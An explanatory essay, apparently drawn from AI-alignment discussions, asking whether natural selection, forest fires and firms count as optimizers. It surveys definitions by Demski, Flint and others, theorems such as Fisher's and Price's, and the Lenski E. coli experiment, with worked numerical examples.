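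Steven Byrnes replied that a difference between evolution and machine learning matters only if somebody's argument depends on it. For example, evolution helped produce toenails and machine learning did not, but nobody thinks this ruins the comparison. Only some optimization processes have a system in charge of them. On the explicit objective, Byrnes imagined two machines that make identical changes to a neural network, only one of which ever calculates the objective. Both machines produce the same network for the same reason.

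Fowler guessed that the second machine would be hopelessly inefficient, like a gigantic table of answers worked out in advance. Byrnes answered with a single line of code:

`y *= 1.5 - x * y * y / 2`

This is one step of Newton's method for finding 1/√x. If x is 4, the right answer is 0.5. Starting from a guess of 0.3 and repeating the line gives 0.396, then 0.470, 0.497 and 0.49998. The program is finding the y that minimizes |x − 1/y²|, but it contains only the rule for improving the guess and never calculates that quantity.

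The program is a good counterexample to the clause about explicit representation, because it clearly solves an optimization problem. It also resembles natural selection, in which births and deaths change a population without anything calculating a fitness score.

Byrnes had already used another example against the argument about direction: AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, which learned chess by playing against itself. Its opponent kept changing, and so did the best way to play, but we can say that its objective was always checkmate. Byrnes argued that we can equally say that evolution's objective is always inclusive genetic fitness, even though the behaviour that serves it changes. A third participant added that generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fakes and another tries to spot them, can get stuck cycling through the same few fakes.

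Fowler wrote that the AlphaZero example greatly weakened the original argument, because any reasonable definition has to include AlphaZero's training, and similar training on some other game might well cycle without making progress. Fowler stopped claiming that evolution is different in kind from everything else called an optimizer, but still saw one distinction. AlphaZero's software contains the rules for checkmate, and changing certain bits would change what it learns to do. The nearest equivalent for evolution is to change the environment, which contains no explicit representation of fitness. Fowler remained fairly confident that the explicit-representation clause needs changing.

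Part of the argument about direction still holds, because knowing that the objective is fitness isn't enough to predict which throat colour will be common among the lizards in ten years.

Byrnes guessed that Hubinger and colleagues had included the clause to exclude post hoc objectives, which would let even rocks qualify. The clause could instead require an objective that one can work out fairly easily from how the process works, without simulating all of it. Selection meets this requirement when fitness is constant, because we can infer from inheritance and unequal numbers of offspring that the variants leaving more copies will spread. Unfortunately, fire meets it too, since anyone who knows that burning wood heats the wood next to it can predict that a fire will consume the dry fuel it reaches. Fire still fails the definition, but only because it doesn't search through alternatives, as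 selection does when many variants arise and most are lost.

### Trying many options or acting once

In *Selection vs Control*, published the same year, Abram Demski raises a different objection to the 2019 definition, arguing that people use "optimizer" for two different things. A selection process, of which computer search is the standard example, tries options one after another and gets feedback on how good each one is. Only the final choice matters. A control process gets only one attempt. For example, a heat-seeking missile uses its sensors to steer, but it can't repeat the flight and keep the better one.

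This explains some of the trouble with baselines. A selection process has a list of options and a score for each, so we can compare its choice with a random one. The missile's alternatives are flights that never happened, so an observer has to imagine them.

The 2019 definition covers only selection, so it excludes both the lid and a plant, which does complicated things in complicated surroundings without any stored target. Demski puts these cases on a rough scale. A lid has no sensors or moving parts. A thermostat detects that a room is too cold and corrects it, and a plant is like a very complex thermostat. A guided missile may have a simple model of where its target is without searching. A chess program is a controller because it has only one chance to win each game, but it chooses its moves by searching through a great many possible moves. Demski observes that using search in this way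 is the best known way to build a powerful controller.

Demski had difficulty saying where selection ends and control begins. The most promising idea was that only the end result matters in selection, as when engineers train a network for millions of steps before anyone uses it, while every step matters in control. Natural selection doesn't fit this definition, because every generation has to survive and breed, so every step matters, yet Demski calls it "obviously a selection process". The value of a mutation can also depend on which others have already spread, whereas in Demski's typical selection process earlier choices don't affect how good later options are. Demski ended up somewhat confused, and suggested that selection and control may be two ways of analysing something rather than two kinds of thing.

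Even so, the distinction sorts the three cases fairly well. Natural selection is selection, with the reservations above. A firm is mostly a controller with selection inside it. It can't charge one price this spring and then rerun the spring at another, but its managers can compare forecasts for both prices beforehand. Demski warns that this kind of search is only as good as the model behind it. A manager who chooses the best of fifty budgets has optimized the forecast, and customers may not behave as it predicts. Firms may also be selected from outside. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* suggests treating firms and markets as nested optimization processes, and in a market where unprofitable firms go bankrupt, each firm is one of the options being selected among.

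Fire doesn't generate alternatives and compare them, and it doesn't correct for disturbances as a thermostat does. A thermostat turns up the heating when a room gets colder, but a fire that reaches damp wood burns more slowly or goes out.

In *Optimisation*, a more recent essay, Raymond Douglas makes a related distinction between predictive and selective optimization. A hacker gets into a secure system by predicting what will work, while bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic because the resistant ones survive. Douglas doesn't think the distinction is perfectly sharp, and counts humans' evolved talent for lying as both.

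The distinction helps predict what will happen when conditions change. A predictive optimizer can change its plan, as long as its picture of the world is still right. The products of selection often do badly in unfamiliar conditions. For example, an appetite that once helped people survive now leads some of them to eat too much ice cream. Similarly, if a manager calculated a firm's price, it should change soon after a tax does, but if the price is a habit that survived because firms with worse habits closed, it may stay the same until more firms close.

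Some of Douglas's readers doubted that the categories are clear. Douglas counts gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, as selective. One reader objected that it has no population of candidates and rejects nothing. Another replied that it chooses among all the small steps it could take, which is roughly the same thing.

Fire somewhat resembles natural selection, because its embers start new fires, some of which die out while others spread. But a new fire doesn't inherit whatever made the old one burn well. How it burns depends on the fuel and weather where the ember lands, so fires don't get better at burning over generations the way bacteria get better at surviving antibiotics.

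### Broad basins and small targets

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defines an optimizing system rather than a separate optimizer. The system includes both whatever is doing the optimizing and whatever it works on. It tends to move towards a small target set from any starting state in a larger basin of attraction, and it keeps doing so if disturbed on the way. A reviewer pointed out that the last condition is redundant, since a disturbed system that is still in the basin will by definition still head for the target.

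For a ball rolling in a valley, the basin is every place in the valley where the ball could start, and the target set is the bottom. If you push the ball while it is rolling, it still reaches the bottom. The ball in LessWrong's entry could get stuck in a pit on the way down, but Flint includes every pit in the target set.

A tree is a much more impressive optimizing system. It can start as a seed or a sapling, and it grows towards one of the many shapes a full-sized tree can have. If you cut it down, it may sprout a new trunk. Billiard balls don't form an optimizing system, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. A satellite doesn't either, because a push leaves it in a new orbit.

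Flint describes optimizing systems by three properties. Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance the system can withstand, and how large they can be. A ball with a robot to look after it is more robust than a ball alone, because the robot can lift it over a fence. Duality is how clearly we can separate the part that optimizes from the part it works on. This is easy for a robot moving a vase and impossible for a tree. Retargetability is whether a microscopic change would make the system aim equally well at something else. Altering a few bits in the robot's memory could send the vase to another table, but no such change will send a ball to a different valley. The tree is in between, because giving it leaves of another shape would mean changing the DNA in all its cells.

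The lid is not an optimizing system on this account. The water starts in the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin, and a molecule outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in. On the liver, Flint answers that a person earning money and the surrounding economy together are an optimizing system, but that we shouldn't expect to find the part that does the optimizing, just as we wouldn't ask whether a planet or its star does the orbiting.

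Dovetail is more hopeful about finding the part responsible for the optimization. Its page *Optimizer* proposes much the same test as Altair's, which is to change one region and see whether the optimization still happens. This test seems to count the liver as an optimizer again, since damaging it would stop the person from earning. It also gives odd results for fire. The match passes, because wetting it would have prevented the whole fire, but an hour later there may be no single patch of forest where a change would make any difference.

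### Is a burnt forest a small target?

To apply Flint's definition to fire, suppose a dry, unbroken forest has at least one tree alight. The basin is every arrangement of burning, burnt and untouched trees in which a flame has dry fuel within reach. The target set is the forest with everything that can burn burnt. The forest will still reach the target set if someone moves a burning log or puts out half of the front, or if a light shower passes over. A day of heavy rain or a wide enough strip cleared around the flames would take the forest out of the basin.

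Whether the target is small depends on how we describe the forest. A map of 100 cells, each either alight or untouched, has 2^100 − 1 possible starting patterns with at least one cell alight. If the fire always spreads to every cell, they all end in the same pattern, so the target is tiny.

The answer is different if we count arrangements of atoms. Flint says that the universe as a whole is at best an extremely weak optimizing system, because the disordered states it is heading for make up nearly all possible states. Similarly, burning wood becomes ash, smoke and heat, and the same atoms have vastly more possible arrangements in that state than in a living forest.

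Daniel C, in *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (2025), gives the general reason. The microscopic laws of physics are reversible, so two different states of a closed system never lead to the same later state. Many states can therefore funnel into a few only in part of the system, and the rest usually has to become more disordered, for example by absorbing waste heat. If we seal the forest in a chamber and count everything, including the smoke, there are at least as many possible final states as initial ones.

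But by that count the ball fails too, because its motion turns into heat in the ground. For Flint's own examples to qualify, we have to look only at chosen features, such as the ball's position. We could just as reasonably choose which ground has burnt, so fire qualifies in the same weak sense as the ball. Fire has no duality, because the wood both burns and spreads the fire. It has little retargetability, because making it spare a particular grove requires clearing or soaking the ground around the trees, which is not a microscopic change.

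The reviewer of Flint's essay objected that the definition also includes pandemics and runaway global warming, and proposed that an agent must be able to learn as well as optimize. It must be able to steer many different worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in. A firm can do this to some extent, but a fire can't.

Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, narrows this idea by interpreting a goal as an attractor (what Flint calls a target set) that is far from equilibrium, meaning roughly that it lasts only while energy flows through the system. A ball at rest in a valley and a cold, burnt forest need no energy to stay as they are, so neither has a goal. The moving flames are a better candidate because they keep a fairly steady form while fuel and oxygen pass through them, but then the goal would be to keep burning, and the burnt forest would only be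 a by-product.

In *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026) mapped the robustness of four patterns in Lenia, a simulated grid in which some shapes hold together as they travel. They treated each pattern as an attractor, hid a three-by-three patch of cells from it at one position at a time, and recorded whether it recovered. No hidden patch killed the most robust pattern, though a few made it explode or turn into something else. The most fragile died when the patch was almost anywhere along its front. A fire scientist could do the same with a simulated forest by wetting one cell at a time.

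### Stable populations and unlimited profits

One of Flint's readers suggested applying the definition to natural selection by taking the basin to be every arrangement of a planet's matter that includes living things. The target set would be the arrangements in which the kinds and numbers of living things stay roughly stable. If a predator became so good at hunting that it ate all its prey, it would die out too, and the remaining species would settle into a new balance. Because there are many such balances, the reader thought it wrong to say that selection optimized for intelligence, when life had merely settled into a balance that happened to include it.

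This is a reasonable use of the definition, but the target has little to do with selection. Predators starve when prey is scarce even if they are all genetically identical, so a planet could reach a stable balance without any natural selection. We also can't infer anything from the target about what kinds of organism to expect.

A single population works better. Suppose one type leaves 10% more offspring than the other, whatever their numbers. The basin is every mixture that includes the fitter type, and the target is a population made up only of that type. If a storm cut the fitter type from 54% of the population to 10%, it would be back at 54% in about 25 generations. It might not recover if it were so rare that bad luck could wipe it out. Selection of this kind is also easier to retarget than a tree, since a farmer can turn a flock from wool to milk just by changing which lambs to keep.

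Populations that cycle through the same states are harder to classify. Flint's definition doesn't need a ranking of states, so Fowler's argument about direction doesn't count against it. Flint also allows a target set to be a loop that the system settles into, and gives a satellite in orbit as an example, although the same essay uses the satellite as an example of a system that isn't optimizing. To fit the definition, however, the population has to return to the loop after a disturbance. In the simplest textbook model of three types that beat one another in turn, a disturbed population instead moves to a different loop and stays there, as the satellite would.

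Flint's closest example to a firm is a team building a house in a sealed chamber, with food, materials, a blueprint and suitable incentives. If someone sneaks in at night and knocks down a wall, the team rebuilds it. The system is very retargetable, because changing a few lines on the blueprint produces a different house. Unlike the fire's target, the team's is small even when we count how the materials are arranged, because the bricks and timber end up in one of the very few arrangements that make that house.

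Flint notes that a person trying to get rich has no final state to reach, because a bank balance has no upper limit, and the same is true of a company. We can say which way a profit-seeking firm should move, but not where it should end up, unless we know enough about its costs and customers to work out its best plan.

A firm that does know this may not need to converge on anything. Another of Flint's critics objected that some optimizers solve a problem in a single step. Suppose a firm sells 100 − 2p units a week at a price of p dollars, and each unit costs 10 dollars to make. Its weekly profit is (p − 10)(100 − 2p) dollars. The slope of this formula is 120 − 4p, which is zero at the best price, 30 dollars, where the weekly profit is 800 dollars. The firm calculates this price without improving on a first guess, so it follows no path from a broad basin to a small target.

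A defender of the definition replied that the starting point could be the initial state of the computer doing the calculation. The critic answered that those initial states may not include the target at all, so the target wouldn't be a smaller part of them. A better reply is to look at the firm over a longer period. If the unit cost rises to 20 dollars and the manager repeats the calculation, the price moves to 35. If a clerk then types in the wrong price, someone corrects it. The firm keeps returning to the best price, although each calculation takes only one step.

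The table applies each proposal to the three cases.

| Proposal | Natural selection | Forest fire | Firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the outcome much likelier | Yes | Yes, if the forest would not have burnt anyway | Yes, but so does its boiler |
| Searches internally with an explicit objective | Searches, but has no explicit objective | No | Some managers do; unclear for the whole firm |
| Selection or control | Selection | Neither | Control, with selection inside |
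| Selective or predictive | Selective | Neither | Both |
| Moves from a broad basin to a small target | Yes with constant fitness; not in the simplest cycles | Yes on a map of burnt ground; no if we count atoms | Yes for a fixed task; unclear for profit |
| Has an attractor far from equilibrium | Yes, if the population settles down | Perhaps the flames, but not the burnt forest | Yes, if it keeps to a steady routine |

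## Theorems on whether natural selection maximizes anything

Under Flint's definition, a population can qualify as an optimizing system just by ending up in a small target set. To say that natural selection maximizes something, we also have to name the quantity. The oldest candidate is mean fitness, the average reproductive success of a population's members.

In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright pictured evolution on an adaptive landscape. Each point on the landscape stands for a mixture of gene variants, and its height is the mean fitness of a population with that mixture. Selection moves the population uphill until it reaches a peak. Even if there is a higher peak nearby, the population can't reach it without first going downhill.

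This picture is right in the simplest case. Suppose that half of an asexual population leaves three offspring each and the other half leaves one, regardless of the mix of types in the population. Mean fitness is 2. In the next generation, three quarters belong to the type that leaves three, and mean fitness is 2.5. A generation later it is 2.8, and it keeps rising towards 3.

The philosopher Birch writes in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* that the picture also works for a single gene in a sexual species, as long as mating is random, fitness does not depend on how common the types are, and the types differ only in survival. The standard example is sickle-cell anaemia. People with one copy of the sickle-cell variant resist malaria, while people with two copies have sickle-cell anaemia. Suppose survival in a malarial region is 1 for people with one copy, 0.8 for people with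 none and 0 for people with two. Mean fitness is then highest, at 0.83, when the variant makes up a sixth of all copies of the gene. Selection takes the population to that mixture if both variants are present. But at this peak only 28% of people are born with one copy, the best combination, and nearly 3% are born with sickle-cell anaemia.

### The Price equation and Fisher's theorem

The main attempts to prove something more general start from an equation that George Price published in the 1970s. It splits the change in any average trait, from one generation to the next, into two parts. In the form given by Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, it amounts to this:

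change in average trait = Cov(fitness, trait) / mean fitness + average change from parent to offspring

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to have more offspring. Suppose half the animals are 12 cm long and have three offspring, and the other half are 10 cm long and have one. The covariance is 1 and mean fitness is 2, so the average length rises by 0.5 cm, from 11 to 11.5. If every offspring is 0.2 cm shorter than its parent, the average rises by only 0.3 cm.

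The equation is true of any population because it is an accounting identity. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (Frank, 2026) derives it from the product rule for a change in two multiplied quantities. Economists use the same rule to split the gap between two groups' incomes into a part due to differences in factors such as education and a part due to differences in what each group earns for the same education. The trait in the equation can be anything, so it does not supply an objective.

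But the trait can be fitness itself. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, so if offspring inherit their parents' fitness exactly, mean fitness rises by the variance divided by the mean. In the example, the variance is 1 and the mean is 2, so mean fitness rises by 0.5, from 2 to 2.5. *Cumulants, Moments and Selection* (2025) points out that dividing by the mean is necessary when generations are separate. For continuous growth rates, which the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher had in mind, mean fitness increases at a rate equal to the variance.

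Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection", published in 1930, equates the rate of increase in a population's fitness with its genetic variance in fitness. Since a variance can't be negative, the theorem seems to prove that selection never lowers mean fitness, and Wright took it to support the adaptive landscape. Fisher objected strongly. He had constructed an example in which mean fitness falls, and in 1941, as Frank recounts, he insisted that he had never written about the evolution of mean fitness.

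Price worked out in 1972 what Fisher had probably meant. A gene variant's average effect is roughly how much fitness would change if we gave a randomly chosen individual one more copy of it. Selection makes some variants more common, and the average effects may change at the same time. Fisher's theorem covers only the change in mean fitness that would have occurred if the variants' frequencies had changed but their average effects had not. On this reading the theorem is correct for almost any population, but we can't use it to predict whether mean fitness will rise.

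### From cooperators to defectors

The prisoner's dilemma shows how large the difference can be. Each animal meets one other at random and either cooperates or defects. If two cooperators meet, they have 3 offspring each, and if two defectors meet, they have 1 each. If a defector meets a cooperator, the defector has 5 and the cooperator has none.

In a population of cooperators, each animal averages 3 offspring. Defectors average more offspring than cooperators in the same population, however many of each there are, so once a defector appears its type spreads. If 1 animal in 100 defects at the start, and we ignore chance, more than 99% are defectors after 13 generations. By then, selection alone has reduced the population's mean fitness by about two thirds, to close to 1 offspring per animal.

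We can check Fisher's theorem at the point where half of the animals cooperate. Cooperators then average 1.5 offspring and defectors 3, so the mean is 2.25. In the next generation, only a third cooperate. If each type had kept its old average, the mean would have risen by 0.25 to 2.5. This increase equals the variance in fitness, 0.5625, divided by the original mean, 2.25, as the theorem requires. But every animal now meets more defectors, so cooperators average 1 offspring and defectors about 2.33, and the actual mean falls to 1.89.

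Fisher attributed the rest of the change to a deterioration of the environment, which for him included the other members of the population. *The purpose of adaptation* defends this way of dividing the change, with a similar example in which selfish individuals do best and everyone suffers from living among more of them. According to Frank, Fisher was isolating selection as a force, much as a physicist isolates gravity from friction when studying a falling object. Frank adds that gradient descent also calculates the effect of each parameter in a neural network with the others held fixed. I think this comparison helps Fisher less than it seems to, because a small enough step of gradient descent reduces the network's total error on its training data, but in the prisoner's dilemma even the smallest increase in defectors lowers mean fitness.

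In *Fitness maximization*, Birch objects that selection also causes the deterioration. Selection made defectors more common in the example, so it makes little sense to attribute the 0.25 gain to selection and the larger loss to the environment. Birch compares selection to someone who pushes a population uphill with one hand while reshaping the landscape with the other. The philosopher Samir Okasha had suggested that the theorem describes selection in a constant environment. Birch replies that whenever the average effects depend on the mixture of types, selection can't act without changing the environment in this sense. Okasha's reading then applies only to populations in which everyone already agreed that mean fitness rises.

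Frank sees no way to resolve the dispute and recommends understanding both sides. *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* treats the theorem as resting on two proposed definitions, one of fitness and one of "due to natural selection". Predicting what a population will do doesn't require choosing between definitions, because the prediction requires the whole change and the theorem gives only part of it.

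If an island can support only 1,000 animals, each animal leaves one surviving offspring on average in every generation, so mean fitness, strictly defined as the number of surviving offspring, can't change. Lehmann and Rousset (2014), in *Fitness, inclusive fitness, and optimization*, therefore also track fecundity, the number of offspring before competition removes the excess. They show that a selfish variant spreads if the benefit to its bearer is greater than the harm to neighbours multiplied by R, a measure of how much more likely than chance the neighbours are to share the variant. Suppose R is 1/4, and the variant raises its bearer's fecundity by 2% but lowers the neighbours' by 5%. The variant spreads because 2% is greater than a quarter of 5%, which is 1.25%, and when every animal has it, average fecundity is 3% lower than before.

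*The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (Baez, 2021) proves a different theorem that covers the whole change. It equates the variance in fitness with the square of the speed at which the population's composition changes, measured on a scale taken from information theory. Baez concludes that variance in fitness causes change but not necessarily progress. The theorem holds for populations of defectors, and formally for almost any set of positive quantities whose rates of change depend only on their current values. A simple model of burning and unburnt hectares would also satisfy it, so the theorem can't be what makes selection an optimizer.

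### When genes interact or mutate

Mean fitness can also fall when every type has a constant fitness. Suppose that organisms have one copy each of two genes. The combination ab has fitness 1, AB has fitness 1.2, and the mismatched combinations Ab and aB have fitness 0.5. At first 95% of the population is ab and 5% is AB, so mean fitness is 1.01. Most AB individuals mate with ab individuals. If recombination shuffles the parents' genes freely, half of the offspring of these matings have a mismatched pair, and mean fitness drops to 0.98 in the next generation and 0.97 in the one after. It eventually recovers, but only to 1, because A and B disappear from the population even though AB is the fittest combination.

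That population ends on a peak, although a low one. Birch describes a two-gene model that the statistician Patrick Moran published in 1964, in which mean fitness falls and the population settles far from any peak. Moran concluded that there is no adaptive landscape. *A Survey on Migration-Selection Models in Population Genetics* (2013) reports that two-gene populations can also cycle forever if selection and recombination are of similar strength. But when the effects of the genes add up, mean fitness always rises. Biologists can check for this condition before they use the landscape to make a prediction.

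Mutation also lowers mean fitness, since most mutations are harmful, and it can change which peak a population ends up on. Harris calculates how fast a population grows on a peak when mutation keeps scattering its offspring around the top. In an example with two dimensions of genetic variation, a population on a peak of fitness 10 grows only 5-fold per generation if mutations typically move offspring about 70% of that peak's width. With the same mutations, a population on a peak of fitness 6 that is about seven times as wide grows nearly 5.5-fold, so it outgrows the population on the higher peak, an effect biologists call survival of the flattest.

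Harris then models AI systems that design their own successors, with people deciding which systems get computing power. In this model fitness may fall to zero, but it is sure to reach the highest attainable value if it has an upper limit and every system has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself.

### Cycles with no ranking of types

Selection always favours defectors in the prisoner's dilemma, but it favours no single type consistently in rock–paper–scissors. Suppose a population has three types, and each type's fitness is 1, plus the share of the population that it beats, minus the share that beats it. If 60% play rock, 30% paper and 10% scissors, then rock has fitness 0.8, paper 1.5 and scissors 0.7. Paper spreads, and when it is common enough, scissors becomes the fittest type. Scissors then spreads, and rock becomes the fittest.

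No fixed ranking of the types fits this cycle, which is why cycles of this kind troubled Yudkowsky and Fowler. Mean fitness can't rank whole populations either, because it is exactly 1 in every generation, since whatever one type gains another loses. By Fisher's theorem, selection still raises mean fitness by 0.108 in the generation above, but the change in the population lowers it by the same amount.

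*Disc Game Dynamics* (Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues, 2025) states that "evolution is not, generically, optimization". Selection reduces exactly to climbing a fixed hill only in a narrow class of games, which includes potential games. In most games, it combines climbing with circulation. For games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, the paper shows how to rewrite the standard equations of selection as the equations of linked oscillators, such as pendulums joined by springs. This description is more useful than calling the population an optimizer whose goal keeps changing, because it correctly predicts that the population will keep returning close to mixtures of strategies it has had before.

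Frequency dependence can also lead a population to a stable mixture of types with lower mean fitness than any nearby mixture, as in a 1967 result that Birch cites. Later work suggests that such minima matter in nature, because a population that reaches one may split into two types that then evolve in different directions.

### Birch's four kinds of maximization

These examples are all about mean fitness, but many biologists who say that selection maximizes fitness are thinking of individuals. An ecologist who studies how long a bird should search for food may assume that the bird behaves as if it were maximizing its own reproductive success (as-if maximization). Birch distinguishes four kinds of fitness maximization, since a claim can be about either the mean or individuals, and about either where a population comes to rest or which way it moves.

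| | Where the population comes to rest | Which way it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Mean fitness | It is stable if and only if mean fitness is at a maximum | Selection reliably raises mean fitness |
| Individual fitness | It is stable if and only if every organism has the best feasible traits | Selection reliably moves the population towards that state |

Birch argues that none of the four entails any of the others. A population's equilibria might all be peaks of mean fitness even if the population has no tendency to move towards them, or its mean fitness might always rise but stop before reaching a peak. The sickle-cell population has the highest mean fitness it can reach, although most of its members lack the fittest combination of alleles. Among the defectors, every animal does as well as it can, given what the others do, but mean fitness is as low as possible. So evidence that animals forage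 efficiently doesn't show that selection has raised the mean fitness of their population.

The case for individual maximization may be strongest in the long run. The biologist Peter Hammerstein compared an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops before the last one. The sickle-cell mixture is a temporary stop, because a mutation that gave resistance to malaria without causing anaemia would spread. At the last stop, no available mutation would do better than what the organisms already have. Whether the population gets there depends on the right mutations arising before the environment changes, and theory alone can't settle whether they will.

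### Grafen's Formal Darwinism

The biologist Alan Grafen has tried to prove a connection between selection and individual maximization without relying on mutation. Grafen's project, Formal Darwinism, combines the Price equation with an optimization problem. The options are the traits an organism could have, and the objective is its expected fitness relative to the population's average. If organisms affect one another, the objective is inclusive fitness instead.

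Grafen's theorems use two conditions to link this problem to gene frequencies. A population has "scope for selection" if selection would change the average of some inheritable quantity, real or hypothetical. It has "potential for positive selection" if selection would favour some feasible trait that is present or might appear. Grafen proved that both are absent exactly when every organism has the best feasible trait. If all organisms are equally far from the best, there is potential but no scope. If their fitness differs, there is scope, and each gene's frequency changes in line with its covariance with fitness. Grafen concludes from this that we should generally expect something close to fitness maximization.

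Okasha and Paternotte (2014), in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, reply that the theorems would be equally true in a world where genetics nearly always kept the best traits from spreading. The theorems hold even for sickle-cell anaemia, where selection never gives everyone the best combination of gene variants. So they can't justify ecologists' assumption that selection produces well-designed organisms. Okasha and Paternotte think the theorems might be more useful as conditions that any definition of fitness must meet.

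Birch adds that Grafen's two conditions don't identify the populations that remain unchanged. Suppose everyone has exactly one copy of the sickle-cell variant. They all have the best combination, so there is neither scope nor potential for selection. But with random mating, a quarter of their children will have no copies and another quarter two. With the survival rates above, mean fitness falls from 1 to 0.7 in one generation. Grafen acknowledged that the theorems' treatment of such cases seems to contain "an element of evasion". In a later paper, Birch is more sympathetic and allows that Grafen has simply defined equilibrium in an unusual way. We would still need some reason to think that populations tend to reach this kind of equilibrium.

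Frequency dependence is a further problem because Grafen's proofs assume it is absent. Sarkar argues in *Formal Darwinism* that when frequency dependence is present, selection does not plausibly maximize anything closely related to fitness. One proposed repair is to count the current mixture of types as part of the environment. Each organism then has a well-defined best option, but that option may change in the next generation.

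Ecologists can still use optimization models. Birch considers them a good source of hypotheses, which biologists must then test against what they learn about the genes involved. In *Inclusive Fitness as a Criterion for Improvement*, Birch (2019) similarly recommends inclusive fitness as a standard for judging whether a small change improves an organism, but leaves observation to determine how often selection finds the best design.

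### Quantities that always rise or fall

A defender of maximization can answer that selection maximizes something other than mean fitness. With two types, we can always find such a quantity. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the share of defectors rises in every generation. More generally, if a population's state is a point on a line, and its position alone determines which way it moves, we can always define a quantity that increases as it moves. Finding one therefore tells us very little, and the objective is post hoc unless we can work it out before seeing which way the population moves.

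Lehmann and Rousset give an example in which we can. Suppose that each animal sacrifices itself with probability z, and that a survivor with a self-sacrificing neighbour has seven times the usual number of offspring. By their method, selection takes the population to the z that maximizes (1 − z)(1 + 6z)^R, where R is again relatedness. If R is 1/2, z ends up at about 22%, although average fecundity would be highest at 42%. The formula also makes a real prediction about changed conditions, since it gives a z of 7% if R falls to 1/4. But Lehmann and Rousset find the maximized quantity by calculating the direction of selection at every z and adding up the results, and they doubt that it has any clear biological meaning.

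*The invariance and non-decreasing expectation of an evolutionary path characteristic* (Yu, Hui and colleagues, 2025) proposes another replacement for mean fitness in games with two types. It divides the probability that a population reaches a given mixture of the types under selection and drift by the probability under drift alone. The expected value of this ratio does not fall if selection is weak and the population is large enough. Drift is a sensible baseline, as it was for the ten mutations. However, the ratio is calculated by adding up the differences in payoff between the types along the way, so in the prisoner's dilemma it rises as defectors take over. It measures how far selection has moved the population, whether or not its members are better off.

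The most general proposal uses relative entropy, which measures how far the current mixture of types is from a target mixture. For each type, we multiply its share in the target by the log2 of the ratio of that share to its current share, and add the results. If fitness is constant, the target is a population of only the fittest type. When that type makes up 1 in 1,000 of the population, the distance is log2 1,000, or about 10 bits, and it shrinks to zero as the type takes over. Fruit of Preterition's blog post *Selection As Noisy Channel*, which calls natural selection "an optimizing process", derives the same number as the total cost of spreading the fittest type, whether its advantage is large or small. The post assumes fixed fitnesses and asexual organisms.

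In *Relative Entropy in Biological Systems*, Baez and Pollard (2015) build on work by the mathematician Marc Harper to extend the idea to frequency dependence. They prove that, in the standard continuous-time model, a population's distance to a target mixture never increases if and only if the target does at least as well against every possible population as that population does against itself. They describe the distance as the information the population still has to learn.

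In a population of hawks, which fight over food, and doves, which share it, two hawks that meet each lose 1 and two doves that meet each gain 1. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gains 2 and the dove gains nothing. Equal numbers of hawks and doves meet the condition. If hawks start at 10% of the population, the distance to this target is 0.74 bits, and it falls steadily to zero. Meanwhile, the mean payoff falls from 0.98 to 0.5. *Geometry of the Fitness Surface and Trajectory Dynamics of Replicator Systems* (2026) connects local maxima of mean fitness with evolutionarily stable states, which are mixtures that small groups of invaders can't displace. The connection can't hold for every stable state, because the equal mix of hawks and doves is stable even though the mean would be higher with fewer hawks.

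In rock–paper–scissors, the distance from a population with a third of each type stays constant in continuous time. With separate generations it grows, and for the population in the example above it goes from 0.35 bits to 0.43 in one generation. Baez and Pollard also prove that relative entropy never increases in a wide range of random processes without selection, including simple models of diffusing molecules. So finding a quantity that never increases is not enough to distinguish selection from diffusion.

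The result about hawks and doves is still useful because it guarantees that a population with some of each will approach the target from any starting point, but it doesn't identify the target. If h is the share of hawks, hawks average 2 − 3h and doves average 1 − h, and setting these equal gives the target of one half. If fights become more dangerous, so that two hawks now lose 3 each, hawks average 2 − 5h and the population moves towards one quarter hawks. Someone who knew only that selection minimizes the distance to a target could not have predicted this. They would have to solve the new game first, and they would then already know where the population will go.

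## Experiments and field studies of natural selection

The theorems do not show how often selection in real populations behaves like hill climbing. Biologists can keep a population in the laboratory and measure its fitness as it evolves. They can also work out the best behaviour for an animal in the wild and check whether the animal behaves that way.

### Twelve flasks of bacteria

The best-known evolution experiment began in 1988, when the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from nearly identical ancestors. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into a flask of fresh medium containing a little glucose. The bacteria multiply about a hundredfold, which takes six to seven generations, and stop growing when the glucose runs out. Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025) reports that the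 experiment had reached 82,000 generations when it returned to the university after a few years in Texas.

The researchers freeze samples every 500 generations. The bacteria revive when thawed, so a population can compete against its own ancestors. The researchers mix the two in one flask and count each type before and after they grow. Fitness is the evolved population's growth rate divided by the ancestor's. A population with a fitness of 1.5 doubles three times while the ancestor doubles twice.

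If the populations were approaching a peak, their fitness should level off. In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski fitted two curves to the first 50,000 generations. With t as the number of generations, the curves are:

with a ceiling: fitness = 1 + 0.7007 t / (t + 4431)

without a ceiling: fitness = (1 + 0.00515 t)^0.0950

The first curve cannot pass 1.70. The second, called a power law, rises more and more slowly but has no limit. At 60,000 generations they give 1.65 and 1.72, so telling them apart takes a lot of careful measurement. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) reports more than 1,100 competitions with nine of the populations. The common opponent was a strain from generation 40,000, because small differences are easier to measure between close rivals. Average fitness rose by 5.1% between generations 40,000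 and 60,000. The power law had predicted a rise of 3.9%, and the curve with a limit had predicted only 1.3%.

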